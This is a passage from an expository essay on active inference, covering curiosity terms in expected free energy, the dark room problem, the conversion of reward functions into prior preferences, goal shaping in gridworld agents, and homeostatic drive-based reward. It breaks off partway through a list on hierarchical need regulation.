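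An agent that can learn about its model can also seek out chances to do so. Torresan and colleagues subtract two novelty terms from the score:

G(π) = risk + ambiguity − novelty about observations − novelty about transitions

The first novelty term is how much the agent expects to learn about how states produce observations, and the second is how much it expects to learn about how actions change states. Both are information gains, like epistemic value, but they concern the lasting rules of the environment rather than its current state.

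This can change the forager's choice. Suppose its estimate of 80 percent for patch B rests on counts of only eight meals and two failures. One more visit would then provide an expected 0.046 nats of information about B's true rate. This lowers B's score from 0.545 to 0.499, below A's 0.511, so the agent now tries B. Once the counts reach 80 and 20, the novelty falls to 0.005 nats and the agent prefers A again. Because novelty shrinks with experience, it directs the agent towards whatever it has tried least.

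Visiting a little-known patch to learn its rate is a goal that nobody listed in advance. The agent forms many such goals as its knowledge changes. But they all come from a fixed formula applied to fixed preferences, so the agent is still far from forming new ends.

### A simulated bacterium

Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, gave an early demonstration of how the two kinds of value affect an agent that has to learn its model. They simulated chemotaxis, in which a bacterium swims towards a higher concentration of a chemical. The agent could run straight ahead or tumble to face a random direction. It sensed whether the concentration was rising or falling, and preferred it to rise. It had to learn from experience how running and tumbling affected what it sensed.

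Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions during learning: by expected free energy, by instrumental value alone, by epistemic value alone, and at random. The agents that pursued only their preferences learned compact models suited to the task, but they were prone to what the researchers call a bad bootstrap. For example, if an agent's first few runs happen to take it away from the chemical, its model may predict that running makes things worse. The agent then avoids running, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

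The agents that pursued only information avoided this trap and learned accurate, comprehensive models. But they spent much of their experience on parts of the environment irrelevant to reaching the chemical, so they used data less efficiently. The agents that minimised expected free energy learned compact models and also avoided bad bootstraps. Their models were systematically wrong about the environment, and Tschantz and colleagues found that the agents behaved well partly because of these errors. This makes sense because an agent that usually heads up the gradient mostly needs to know what running does when it is facing that way.

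Kiverstein and colleagues use this simulation as their example of adaptive active inference, in which a system selects actions by their expected consequences. They contrast it with "mere" active inference, which describes swinging pendulums equally well. The simulation supports that distinction, because the agent compares possible futures and a pendulum does not. It gives much less support to the idea that the agent has goals of its own, because the agent learned how to reach rising concentrations but its preference for them was not learned. Like Adler's mutant bacteria, it would head for the chemical even if the chemical did it no good. Tschantz and colleagues say that they did not intend the model as a biologically plausible account of chemotaxis.

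### How much of this needs a new score?

The standard test of information seeking is the T-maze. A reward lies in one of two arms, and a cue elsewhere in the maze reveals which. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) ran agents through 200 episodes of a five-location version. The agents with epistemic terms visited the cue every time and always found the reward. Two otherwise similar agents without these terms never visited the cue and found the reward in 48 and 52 percent of episodes.

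An agent that only maximises reward can still value information, although Da Costa and colleagues come close to denying this when they discuss their T-maze. One arm of the maze pays 1,000 dollars per time step and the other costs 1,000. The agent starts in the middle and makes two moves. Da Costa and colleagues report that a reward maximiser has no reason to prefer one first move over another, because each has an expected reward of zero.

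That is true only of an agent that looks one move ahead. If it stays put and then guesses, it averages zero over the two moves. If it goes to the cue and then to the correct arm, it gets 1,000 dollars for certain. A reward maximiser that plans both moves, and accounts for what it will know after the first, has a reason to prefer the cue to staying put.

Going straight into an arm also averages 1,000 dollars, because the agent ends with either 2,000 or nothing. A reward maximiser is indifferent between this and the cue, while the active inference agent chooses the cue because it is safer. Da Costa and colleagues count this aversion to risk as an advantage. They acknowledge that small adjustments to the rewards would make a reward maximiser behave the same way, but argue that finding the right adjustments is impractical in complex environments.

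*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (Kouw, 2026) compares active inference with a planner called Q-MDP. Active inference reached the rewarding arm in 100 percent of trials and Q-MDP in 82 percent. But Q-MDP assumes that all uncertainty will disappear on its own, so it has no reason to act just to gather information. These experiments are good evidence that the epistemic term produces sensible exploration, but they do not show that the term is necessary for it, because none of the rival agents plans for reward while anticipating what it will learn.

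### Does the score follow from the free energy principle?

Supporters of active inference often present curiosity as a consequence of minimising free energy. If they are right, an agent built only to keep itself in its preferred states would also be curious, and its designer would not have to add a bonus for exploring.

According to the usual argument, an agent that minimises free energy must also do so in its beliefs about its own policies. It must therefore expect to follow policies that will minimise free energy, because otherwise it would select policies that do not, and would not be a free energy minimiser. Since it does not know what it will observe, it has to minimise the free energy it expects.

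Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept this much but deny that it leads to the standard score. They argue that a true extension of free energy into the future should keep two properties of the original. It should measure the gap between the agent's beliefs after an observation and its model, and it should never be lower than the surprisal, or here the expected surprisal. They propose a quantity with both properties, the free energy of the future, and set it beside the standard one:

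Free energy of the future = E[ln q(s | o) − ln p*(o, s)]

Expected free energy = E[ln q(s | π) − ln p*(o, s)]

The two formulas differ only in their first term. The upper one uses the beliefs the agent would have after the observation, and the lower one uses the beliefs it would have before. Subtracting the lower from the upper leaves the expected information gain. Expected free energy is therefore the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain, and subtracting that gain is what makes the agent curious.

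The subtraction also makes the standard score lower than the expected surprisal when beliefs are accurate, so reducing the score does not necessarily reduce the surprisal. For patch A, the expected surprisal under the agent's preferences is 1.204, and the expected free energy is 0.511.

Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement for the standard score that preserves curiosity, called the free energy of the expected future. It measures the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it wants. Like the standard score, it rewards information, but it does not penalise ambiguity.

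Kenny reached a similar conclusion in 2025. He found that the usual derivation of the score relies on two approximations that together imply hidden states and observations are independent. Observations would then carry no information about the states, so the agent would have nothing to be curious about. He calls this "clearly problematic".

#### Later derivations

In 2024, Da Costa and colleagues derived expected free energy without starting from variational free energy. They consider an agent and an environment that evolve together according to probabilistic laws, and ask how likely the agent is to take a certain course of action, given its history. They assume that the possible histories are countable and that the agent is "precise", meaning that a detailed enough description of the environment would determine everything the agent senses and does. They define its preferences as the probabilities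 of what will happen to it, averaged over the actions it might take. Two terms in the equations then cancel, and the negative log probability of a course of action exactly equals its expected free energy.

The proof works, but it has two limitations. First, it defines preferences as whatever tends to happen to the agent, so a man who keeps losing his keys would count as preferring to lose them. Second, it shows that one can describe such an agent as minimising expected free energy, but this gives an engineer no particular reason to use that score for preferences chosen in some other way.

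Second, the assumption of precision removes one of the two terms that the derivation is supposed to explain. If the state of the environment determines what the agent senses, then knowing that state leaves no uncertainty about the agent's observations. Ambiguity measures that uncertainty, so it is zero for every policy. In patch B, however, ambiguity is 0.5 and decides the outcome. Models like that one describe the environment too coarsely to meet the assumption.

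Nuijten and colleagues instead keep ordinary variational free energy and change the agent's model by adding "epistemic priors". Among other things, these make states that give clear observations, and observations that would teach the agent about its model, more probable in advance. Minimising variational free energy in the enlarged model then minimises the average expected free energy plus a cost for changing beliefs. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends this method to agents that learn three sets of model parameters at once.

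This is a gain because planning and perception can now use the same procedure. But Nuijten and colleagues chose the epistemic priors to yield the expected free energy, so explaining why an agent should be curious requires explaining why it should have these priors.

Kouw makes the added assumption even easier to see. His agent pursues its preferences subject to a minimum amount of learning, which he sets equal to the entropy of the preferences. This constraint determines the weight on information gain. A weight of 1 gives the standard score, and a weight of 0 gives an agent with no curiosity. In the two-patch example, the weight is about 0.77 when the preferred probability of "fed" is 0.9. At 0.99, the agent already meets the minimum, so the weight falls to 0.

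The choice between these scores affects what an agent does. Here is how they rank the patches when the preferred probability is 0.9:

| Score | Patch A | Patch B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected free energy | 0.511 | 0.545 | A |
| Free energy of the future | 1.204 | 0.545 | B |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.511 | 0.044 | B |
| Kouw's constrained score | 0.669 | 0.545 | B |

Only the standard score sends the forager to A. Millidge and colleagues therefore seem to be right on their main point, that free energy minimisation alone does not determine how curious an agent should be. The later derivations recover the standard score, but each needs a further assumption. The score still plainly works in mazes, but a designer has to build in the agent's curiosity, just as they build in its taste for food.

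### Why an agent cannot list every policy

The simplest way to plan is to score every possible sequence of actions. With four actions, each extra step multiplies the number of sequences by four, so there are 64 sequences of three steps, about a million of ten and about a trillion of twenty. The agent also has to predict its beliefs and observations at each step of every sequence, which takes a lot of computation even for one sequence if there are many hidden states.

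Fixed sequences are also a poor way to plan when the agent will learn something along the way. A person about to look at a map needs a rule that specifies what to do for each thing the map might show, rather than a fixed plan to turn left. But there are far more rules than sequences. With four actions and two possible observations after each one, there are 16,384 different rules for three steps, and more than a billion for four.

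Nuijten and colleagues show what an agent loses by considering only fixed sequences of actions. In their second maze, a cue reveals which of two locations is the right goal, but leaving the cue puts the agent in a random place, so no fixed sequence reliably reaches the goal from there. An agent that compared fixed sequences undervalued the cue, visiting it in 66 percent of episodes and reaching the goal in 61 percent. It could replan after each step, which helped once it had visited the cue, but it could not account for this later replanning when deciding whether to visit. An agent that planned with rules linking states to actions visited the cue and reached the goal in every episode.

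Researchers have several ways to avoid the full list. Some agents search a tree of possible futures and explore only the promising branches. Others plan at several levels, so that one step at the top, such as going to the kitchen, stands for many steps below. In Nuijten and colleagues' method, the agent stores a separate rule for each time step and improves all the rules together, so storage grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially.

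These shortcuts also limit what an agent can choose, because it cannot follow a policy it never considers. Whoever decides which policies to search, or how to group actions into larger ones, shapes the agent's behaviour without changing its preferences.

The method of Nuijten and colleagues let an agent plan 20 steps ahead in a task where it had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the squares next to it. Two standard active inference planners could not run on this task because they need a complete list of states and observations. The new agent succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes, but so did a version without the epistemic priors, which drive the agent to seek information. That version also took slightly fewer steps on average. Both agents came across the key and the door as they moved around, so the priors gave no advantage. The world was only six squares by six, and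 each decision took 3,000 rounds of numerical optimisation.

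## Prior preferences and who supplies them

An agent that minimises surprisal could seemingly succeed by going into a dark, silent, empty room, where each observation is the same as the last, and staying there. Animals don't do this, and a robot that did wouldn't be useful. Philosophers call this objection the dark room problem. The usual answer depends almost entirely on what the agent expects and prefers, and so on whoever supplies those preferences.

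### The dark room

Friston, Thornton and Clark discuss the problem in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston replies that surprisal is always relative to a model. A dark room is very uniform, but it is surprising to an agent whose model predicts food and light.

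Suppose an animal's model gives light a probability of 0.9 and darkness 0.1. In a permanently dark room, its surprisal is 2.30 nats at every step. In a meadow that is light nine-tenths of the time, its surprisal averages only 0.33 nats, even though the observations there vary more. The animal should therefore leave the room. For a species whose model gives darkness the higher probability, the room is a good place to be. Friston points out that such species live in caves.

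This deals with the dark room but not with every dull room. If a lamp in the room never went out, the same animal would have a surprisal of 0.11 at every step, which is lower than its average in the meadow. An agent that scores places by risk would still choose the meadow, because risk compares the distribution of observations it expects with the distribution it prefers. The meadow matches its preferences exactly and has a risk of zero, while the lit room has a risk of 0.11 and the dark room 2.30.

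Thornton finds the reply unsatisfactory because, if an agent can have any model, any behaviour minimises surprisal under some model, and the principle is true by definition. He imagines four camera robots filming a football match, all of which minimise surprisal. A patch of pink appears in the corner of the picture. One robot expects pictures of solid objects in ordinary light, so it moves to get a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. Another expects pictures made of blobs and does nothing. A third expects checked textures and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The last has a model of the world much like a person's, so it recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

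Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average free energy in its environment. But the robot that expects blobs seems to do very well by that test, despite being useless as a camera operator. Clark similarly points out that a wood supports many species with very different expectations, and that it is hard to see what would make one of them the best. Somebody has to decide what job the robots are for in order to rank them.

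### Does predicting that you will leave explain why you leave?

In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Sun and Firestone revived the objection against predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain's central task is to minimise errors in its own predictions. They answer the reply that hunger would drive anyone out of the room by pointing out that someone lying in the dark can predict that they will get hungrier. Predictable hunger produces no prediction error, so the theory needs the agent to predict that it will be fed, or that it will not stay.

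Sun and Firestone think that predictions of this kind are either false or trivial. On this account, people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had a similar difficulty explaining all behaviour by reinforcement. Nobody else rewards people for talking to themselves, so he proposed that they reward themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that this kind of explanation is empty because it fits anything a person might do.

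They also describe a puzzle about thirst. If a thirsty woman predicts that she will drink, she can remove the prediction error by finding water or by ceasing to predict that she will drink, which is often easier. People on religious fasts and hunger strikes seem to revise this prediction, which challenges the reply a theorist might give, that it is too basic to survival to be revised.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that agents make optimistic predictions. The body keeps predicting adequate blood sugar even in a famine, and this drives the search for food. Whether an agent acts to fulfil a prediction or revises it depends on precision, the agent's confidence in that prediction. A few bodily predictions have high precision from birth. Others gain it through habit or from other people, and a hunger striker's political commitments can temporarily outweigh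 her hunger. Predictions can also lose precision. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz, and then finds that she is not very good at maths, settles on a more modest belief about herself instead of pursuing the original one as a goal.

Van de Cruys and colleagues partly answer the charge of triviality. They say that once a theorist has specified an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, its behaviour must follow, and experiments can show that it doesn't. That is a real test, provided nobody adjusts the expectations afterwards to fit the result. But the theorist has to supply the initial expectations, because the theory does not derive them.

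Sun and Firestone make a similar complaint in their response, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020). Which forecasts count as optimistic depends on what a person wants, which might be a feast with friends or, for an ascetic, a day of solitary meditation. They also imagine a "Homeostatic Room", where a drip supplies nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature right. The room would meet every bodily expectation, but few people would choose to stay there. If the theorist adds expectations about friends and hikes to explain why people would leave, the expectations start to look like an ordinary list of desires.

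Pessimistic predictions are a further problem. A man who expects to drink too much tonight may ask his friends to stop him. If people acted to fulfil their predictions, he would drink more, and his friends, who now expect it too, would encourage him.

This is a serious problem for a theory in which the same state is both a forecast and a wish. Most simulated active inference agents avoid it because they keep their preferences separate from their forecasts. Such an agent can predict that an evening with plenty of cash will end badly, and so leave the cash at home. But a separate distribution of preferred outcomes is very hard to distinguish from a set of desires.

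Some defenders of the free energy principle also dislike the talk of optimism. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) notes that an agent that seeks the dark would also be optimistic in this sense, since it expects to end up in its characteristic states. The paper favors the original reply, that some agents' models predict darkness and others' do not.

### Can curiosity get the agent out?

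Seth, Millidge and two colleagues give a different answer in *Curious Inferences* (2020). An agent that minimises free energy over a long period has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it will leave the room to explore, even if this raises its prediction error for a while. They say this curiosity arises naturally from the mathematics. Earlier that year, however, three of the four had argued in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that the curiosity produced by the standard score does not follow from free energy minimisation alone.

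Sun and Firestone object that the reply never says how long the period is. They mention a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip, with little time left to use anything learned from it. Expected free energy handles this case better than the long-run argument, because it values information whether or not the agent can use it later. It does less well with someone who rereads a favourite poem they already know by heart.

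Preferences can also outweigh curiosity. A stronger preference for being fed kept the forager away from the informative patch, and a strong enough preference for darkness would keep an agent in the dark room however curious it was.

The philosopher Colin Klein, commenting on the exchange, warns that a theory can fit everything people do and still be wrong about how they do it. He thinks predictive processing has arguably failed to explain motivation satisfactorily. This matters a great deal to anyone studying brains, but less to an engineer, who can build a robot with prior preferences whether or not animals work that way. The engineer's difficulty is closer to the question of whether anyone can specify which surroundings an organism's actions should lead it to occupy, if not the dark room. *The Problems with Prediction* (2017) includes this question among the concerns behind the dark room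 problem.

An active inference agent's prior preferences specify all of its goals except a general drive to learn. The same equations will lead one agent into the light and another into a cave, depending only on their preferences. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) attributes an animal's preferences to natural selection and learning, and gives an aversion to low blood sugar as an example of an innate one. An artificial agent has no evolutionary history, so a designer usually supplies its preferences.

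### Turning a reward into a preference

A designer who already has a reward function can convert it into prior preferences. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, make the preferred probability of a state proportional to the exponential of its reward:

p*(s) = exp(β × R(s)) / Σ exp(β × R(s′))

R(s) is the reward in state s, and the sum runs over all states s′, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the agent favours states with higher rewards. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 2 at its charger, 1 in the corridor and 0 in the stairwell. With β = 1, the preferred probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With β = 3, they are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002.

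Taking the logarithms of the preferences converts them back into rewards. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to every reward leaves the preferences unchanged.

This does not yet mean that the agent will maximise reward. If it can observe its state directly, there is no ambiguity, and its expected free energy is just the risk:

risk = expected surprisal − entropy

The expected surprisal, measured under the agent's preferences, falls as expected reward rises. But the formula also subtracts the entropy of the predicted states, so the agent scores better when it is more uncertain about where it will end up. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping options open, but it can reduce the agent's reward.

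Suppose only two states are possible, the charger with a reward of 1 and the corridor with a reward of 0. One action always takes the robot to the charger. Another takes it to either place with equal probability. With β = 1, the certain action has a risk of 0.31 and the random action has a risk of 0.12, so the robot chooses the random action, even though this halves its expected reward. With β = 2, the risks are 0.13 and 0.43, so it chooses the certain action.

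Da Costa and colleagues prove that the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward, under these conditions:

- The task has a finite number of steps.
- The agent already knows the reward function and how its actions change the state of the world.
- If it cannot observe the state directly, it infers the exact posterior.
- β grows without limit, so that only the states with the highest reward have any preferred probability.

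If several sequences have the same expected reward, the agent favours those that keep its options open and give it informative observations.

Even then, as in the mazes, a fixed sequence of actions can do worse than a rule that responds to what happens. Mathematicians call the most rewarding such rule a Bellman optimal policy. An agent using standard active inference is guaranteed to act optimally in this sense only if it plans one step ahead. When it plans further ahead, it scores an action by adding up all the sequences that start with that action, including those in which it would later choose badly. A newer version, sophisticated inference, works backwards from the last step and assumes that the agent will choose well at each later step. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this version maximises reward over any finite number of steps, as long as the other conditions hold.

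### Has the problem of reward design gone away?

Reward functions are hard to write because an agent pursues the reward it is given rather than what its designer intended. Active inference might seem to avoid this problem by not using rewards. De Vries sees an advantage in making an agent's goals part of its generative model, because an engineer then doesn't have to design rewards separately.

Torresan and colleagues disagree because they think specifying the preferences amounts to designing a reward function. They add that larger active inference agents often use the reward from a standard reinforcement learning task as a preferred observation.

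They are right about the design problem. The formula turns any reward function into preferences, and the logarithm turns them back. An engineer who does not know how much reward a care robot should get for leaving a patient alone therefore does not know what probability its prior preferences should give to that outcome. Da Costa and colleagues also write that rewards and the logarithms of prior preferences are interchangeable.

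Preferences are harder to get right than rewards in one respect, because the designer has to choose their strength as well as their order. If an agent only maximises expected reward, multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change what it does. In active inference, the same change multiplies β by ten, which can alter the agent's behaviour, as it did for the robot that stopped gambling.

The designer still has to decide what the agent should want, but active inference makes other parts of the job easier. The designer does not have to invent a separate bonus for exploration, because choosing the standard score builds one in. Preferences can also be easier to understand than rewards. "Fed on nine visits out of ten" has a clear meaning, whereas the equivalent reward of 2.2 for being fed and 0 for going hungry does not.

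Kiefer has a more fundamental reply. He grants that many simulations specify preferences separately from the rest of the model, and that in practice these preferences work much like an ad hoc reward function, but he calls this "not a deep feature of active inference". An agent can use a single generative model both to predict the world and to specify its preferences. Its preferences are then the model's predictions averaged over the actions the agent might take. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, the 2024 derivation of expected free energy, defines preferences in much this way.

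For example, a designer might build a forager that can search or rest each day and directly senses whether it has eaten. Searching feeds it with a probability of 0.8, and resting with a probability of 0.1. If its model predicts that it will do each on half of its days, the predicted chance of being fed is 45 percent, and this becomes its preference. Searching then has a risk of 0.26 and resting 0.29, so it searches. If its model predicts that it will rest on four days out of five, the preference falls to 24 percent. Searching then has a risk of 0.70 and resting 0.06, so it rests and usually goes hungry.

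This forager's behaviour depends on its model of what it usually does, even though nobody gave it a list of preferences. An animal may inherit its model from a long line of ancestors that usually found food, which would make its expectations a fairly good guide. A new robot has no such history, so an engineer who wants it to search has to build that expectation in.

Kiefer therefore shows that the theory doesn't need a separate list of preferences, but not that a designer can avoid deciding what the agent will pursue. Some researchers have instead tried letting the agent learn its preferences from experience.

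### Four ways to want the same tile

Even when the goal is obvious, the designer has to decide how to express it. Torresan and colleagues tested how much this choice matters on a three-by-three grid with no obstacles. Each agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right one. It could see which tile it was on, but it had to learn what its four actions did. It kept no record of its past actions, so it had to infer them from where it had been.

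An episode had five time steps, which allowed four moves. An agent reaches the goal only by moving right twice and down twice, in any order. Six of the 256 possible sequences do this.

Torresan and colleagues varied the agents' preferences in two ways. First, they gave agents either a hard goal, which puts almost all the preferred probability on one tile, or a soft goal, which spreads it out, with more on the tiles closer to the target. Second, they gave some agents a separate goal for each time step, marking out a path to the corner, and gave the others the same final goal at every step. They call the use of separate goals goal shaping, after the practice in reinforcement learning of giving extra rewards along the way. They ran ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes each.

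| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with a goal for each step | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, with a goal for each step | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Hard, final goal only | Sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60 percent success in most episodes |
| Soft, final goal only | A larger drop around episode 50, then at least 60 percent success in most episodes |

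Without intermediate goals, agents with soft preferences did slightly better overall. They spent 15 percent of their time steps on the goal tile, compared with 14.2 percent for agents with hard preferences. The maximum possible was 20 percent, because the tile takes four moves to reach. With only ten agents of each kind, a difference this small could easily be chance. The advantage of intermediate goals is much clearer.

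However, the agents that followed a marked path settled on one route and learned less about what their actions did elsewhere. The agents with only a final goal found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a path, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

### When ignorance scores better than a solution

As the agents with only a final goal gained experience, they also came to rate some sequences that fail above the ones that succeed. Torresan and colleagues trace this to the risk term, which dominated the scores. The agents had rarely tried these failing sequences and did not know where they led, and the risk term gives a better score when the outcome is uncertain.

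This effect can be large. Suppose the agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.92 to the goal tile and 0.01 to each of the other eight. A route the agent knows will reach the goal crosses three other tiles first. Each of these has a risk of −ln 0.01, or 4.61, and the goal tile has a risk of −ln 0.92, or 0.08, so the total is 13.9. If the agent has no idea where a sequence of actions leads, it gives each of the nine tiles a probability of one-ninth at every step. The risk is only 1.91 per step, or 7.6 over four steps.

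| Sequence of four moves | Expected surprisal | Entropy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to reach the goal | 13.9 | 0 | 13.9 |
| Known never to reach it | 18.4 | 0 | 18.4 |
| Results wholly uncertain | 16.4 | 8.8 | 7.6 |

The known route is better than the unknown one on expected surprisal alone, but the credit for entropy reverses the order. If the agent considered only risk, it would treat the unknown route as about 530 times as probable as the known route, which works.

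A reward maximiser would not make this mistake. These preferences are equivalent to a reward of 4.5 on the goal tile and 0 elsewhere, with β = 1, so the known route gives a reward of 4.5, while the unknown one has an expected reward of 2.0. The proof that active inference maximises reward does not apply to these agents, because they have to learn what their actions do, their preferences have limited strength, and they plan four steps ahead with the standard method.

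Three things kept the agents from failing altogether. An untried sequence has high variational free energy, which lowers its probability, though not always by enough. The agents also chose each move by its combined support from all the sequences, so the six successful ones could together outweigh a failing one that scored better than any of them. Finally, an agent that tries a bad sequence learns that it never reaches the goal, which in the example raises the sequence's risk from 7.6 to 18.4. Torresan and colleagues therefore describe the effect as a hidden drive to explore, in addition to the terms meant to produce exploration.

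They suggest softer goals as a way to limit the problem, but these may not help when a sequence is wholly uncertain. If the preferred probability of a tile falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each step away from the goal, the known route has a risk of 9.3 and the unknown one 2.5. The gap between them grows slightly, from 6.3 to 6.8.

The agent would favor the known route once the goal tile was about 7 million times as probable as each of the others under its prior preferences, compared with 92 times in the example. But preferences this strong would also outweigh the agent's interest in learning, including the learning it needs to find a route in the first place.

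Step-by-step goals solve the problem more neatly. If the preferences give the correct tile a probability of 0.92 at each step, the marked route has a total risk of 0.3, compared with 7.6 for an unknown sequence. But the designer must already know the route. A successful route that shares only its last tile with the marked one still has a risk of 13.9, so the agent has little reason to take it. The most reliable agents in the experiment therefore had the least left to choose, because their designers had specified the route as well as the destination.

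## From bodily needs to current goals

A designer who cannot say where an agent should be at every step can instead give it a few fixed needs and let its condition determine where it goes. A forager then heads for water when thirsty and for food when hungry, without being told which to seek. To choose which need to serve, the agent has to compare them on a single scale.

### Reward as relief

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built such a scale from an old idea in psychology, that outcomes are rewarding because they relieve a need. They describe the body as a set of levels, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a set point, which is its ideal value. The drive measures how far the levels are from their set points overall. The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

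reward = drive before − drive after

In a simple version, the drive is the sum of the squared deficits. An agent with a hunger deficit of 4 and a thirst deficit of 1 has a drive of 16 + 1 = 17. A unit of food would reduce its hunger to 3 and its drive to 10, a reward of 7. A unit of water would remove its thirst and reduce the drive to 16, a reward of 1. The agent therefore eats. The next unit of food brings a reward of 5, and the one after that 3. By then both deficits are 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer food or water. If every unit of food earned a reward of 7, the agent would go on eating.

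Squared deficits treat each need separately, so thirst has no effect on how much food is worth. Keramati and Gutkin's full formula is more flexible:

drive = (Σ |set point − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the needs, and the modeller chooses n and m. If n is larger than m and both are above 1, a strong need makes it less rewarding to relieve the others. With n = 4 and m = 2, a unit of food is worth 7.0 to the agent above, but it would be worth only 4.3 if the thirst deficit were also 4. Animals show the same pattern. For example, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

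An agent that simply added up these rewards could starve itself at no cost. If it let a deficit grow from 0 to 5, it would lose 25, and when it finally ate its fill it would gain 25, so it would do as well as an agent that had stayed fed throughout. Reinforcement learners usually avoid this because they discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. With D for the drive at each step, the discounted total is:

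Σ γᵗ(D_t − D_{t+1}) = D_0 − (1 − γ)(D_1 + γD_2 + γ²D_3 + …)

The agent cannot change D_0, the drive it starts with, so it can raise the total only by keeping the later drives low. Keramati and Gutkin prove in general that, with discounting, the policy that collects the most reward also minimises the discounted sum of deviations from the set points. Without discounting, the total depends only on the first and last drives.

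The agent can also learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The animals' temperature fell markedly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, they received the cue without the ethanol and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up at the cue. The simulated agent could either warm itself at the cue or do nothing, and it learned to warm itself because this kept its temperature closer to the set point.

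In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, agents that learned from relief learned to turn back long before they reached extreme states, so an agent may not have to come close to death to find out that this is bad. The agents started 30 units from the set point and moved one unit at a time, and the worst of 100,000 strayed to 61. Learning this way protects an agent only if the limits of what it can survive lie further out than that and no single action can carry it past them.

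Food takes time to digest, so the model bases reward on the relief an agent expects from what it tastes. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to their stomachs. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. Such an agent can pursue a taste that brings no relief, like the mutant bacteria that swim towards a sugar they cannot use.

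### Needs as preferences

These numbers carry over almost unchanged to active inference. Keramati and Gutkin point out that one can treat the drive as the surprisal of the organism's internal state. The preferred probability of a state is then proportional to e^(−drive), which for squared deficits gives a bell curve around each set point. Under the preferences of the agent with a drive of 17, eating leads to a state about 1,100 times as probable as its present one, and drinking leads to a state only 2.7 times as probable.

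*Life-inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (2023) makes the same connection and interprets prior preferences as internal set points that replace a reward function. The preferences are usually over interoceptive signals, or signals about the inside of the body. *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) gives the example of an animal that prefers signals indicating that it is fed.

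As with other predictions, precision determines whether the agent acts on such a preference or revises it. Suppose it expects a temperature of 37 degrees and its sensors read 39. If it gives its expectation nine times as much weight as its sensors, it will estimate 37.2 degrees, and the 1.8-degree gap between that estimate and the reading will drive it to cool down. If it gives the sensors nine times as much weight, it will estimate 38.8, leaving a gap of only 0.2 degrees to correct.

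This failure occurred in simulations of body temperature that Tschantz and others published in 2022. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the set point was too imprecise compared with the signals from the body, the agents changed their beliefs about the set point instead of regulating their temperature. A designer who wants a need to stay fixed must therefore specify both its ideal level and how firmly the agent holds to it.

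### Acting before the need is urgent

The 2022 simulations also show how control of the body can become steadily more far-sighted. The simplest agent had only reflexes, which corrected its temperature after it had changed, a process called homeostasis. A slightly more complex agent adjusted its set point according to what it inferred about its surroundings, so a cue could trigger a correction before its temperature changed. This is a basic form of allostasis, which means acting in advance to prevent a deviation. The most complex agent also had a planner, which chose between actions by predicting how far each would leave its temperature from the preferred value. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes a similar range in people, from sweating to seeking shelter or buying an umbrella.

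Planning can lead an agent to make its condition worse for a while. A walker at the last spring before a four-hour crossing is not thirsty, but she will lose one unit of water an hour. If she doesn't drink, the squared deviations from her preferred water level, at the spring and after each hour, will be 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, a total of 30. If she drinks two units more than she wants, they will be 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, a total of 10. An agent that considers only its present state would walk past the spring, while one that adds up the deviations over the whole journey would drink. Her preferences are the same either way, but planning gives her the goal of drinking before she is thirsty.

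Long delays between an action and its effect on the body make this kind of planning necessary. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, point out that blood sugar may rise only minutes or hours after a meal, so a hungry animal cannot use changes in its blood sugar to guide each action. It has to learn a model that connects events it can control now, such as having a burger in its mouth, with the later rise in blood sugar. It can then pursue the burger as a stand-in for higher blood sugar.

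Pezzulo and colleagues propose that the brain does this with a hierarchy, in which each level predicts events over a longer period than the one below. A need becomes an action roughly as follows:

1. Interoceptive signals, or a forecast of them, indicate that blood sugar will soon be too low.
2. A high level of the model predicts a course of events that would prevent this, such as making dinner.
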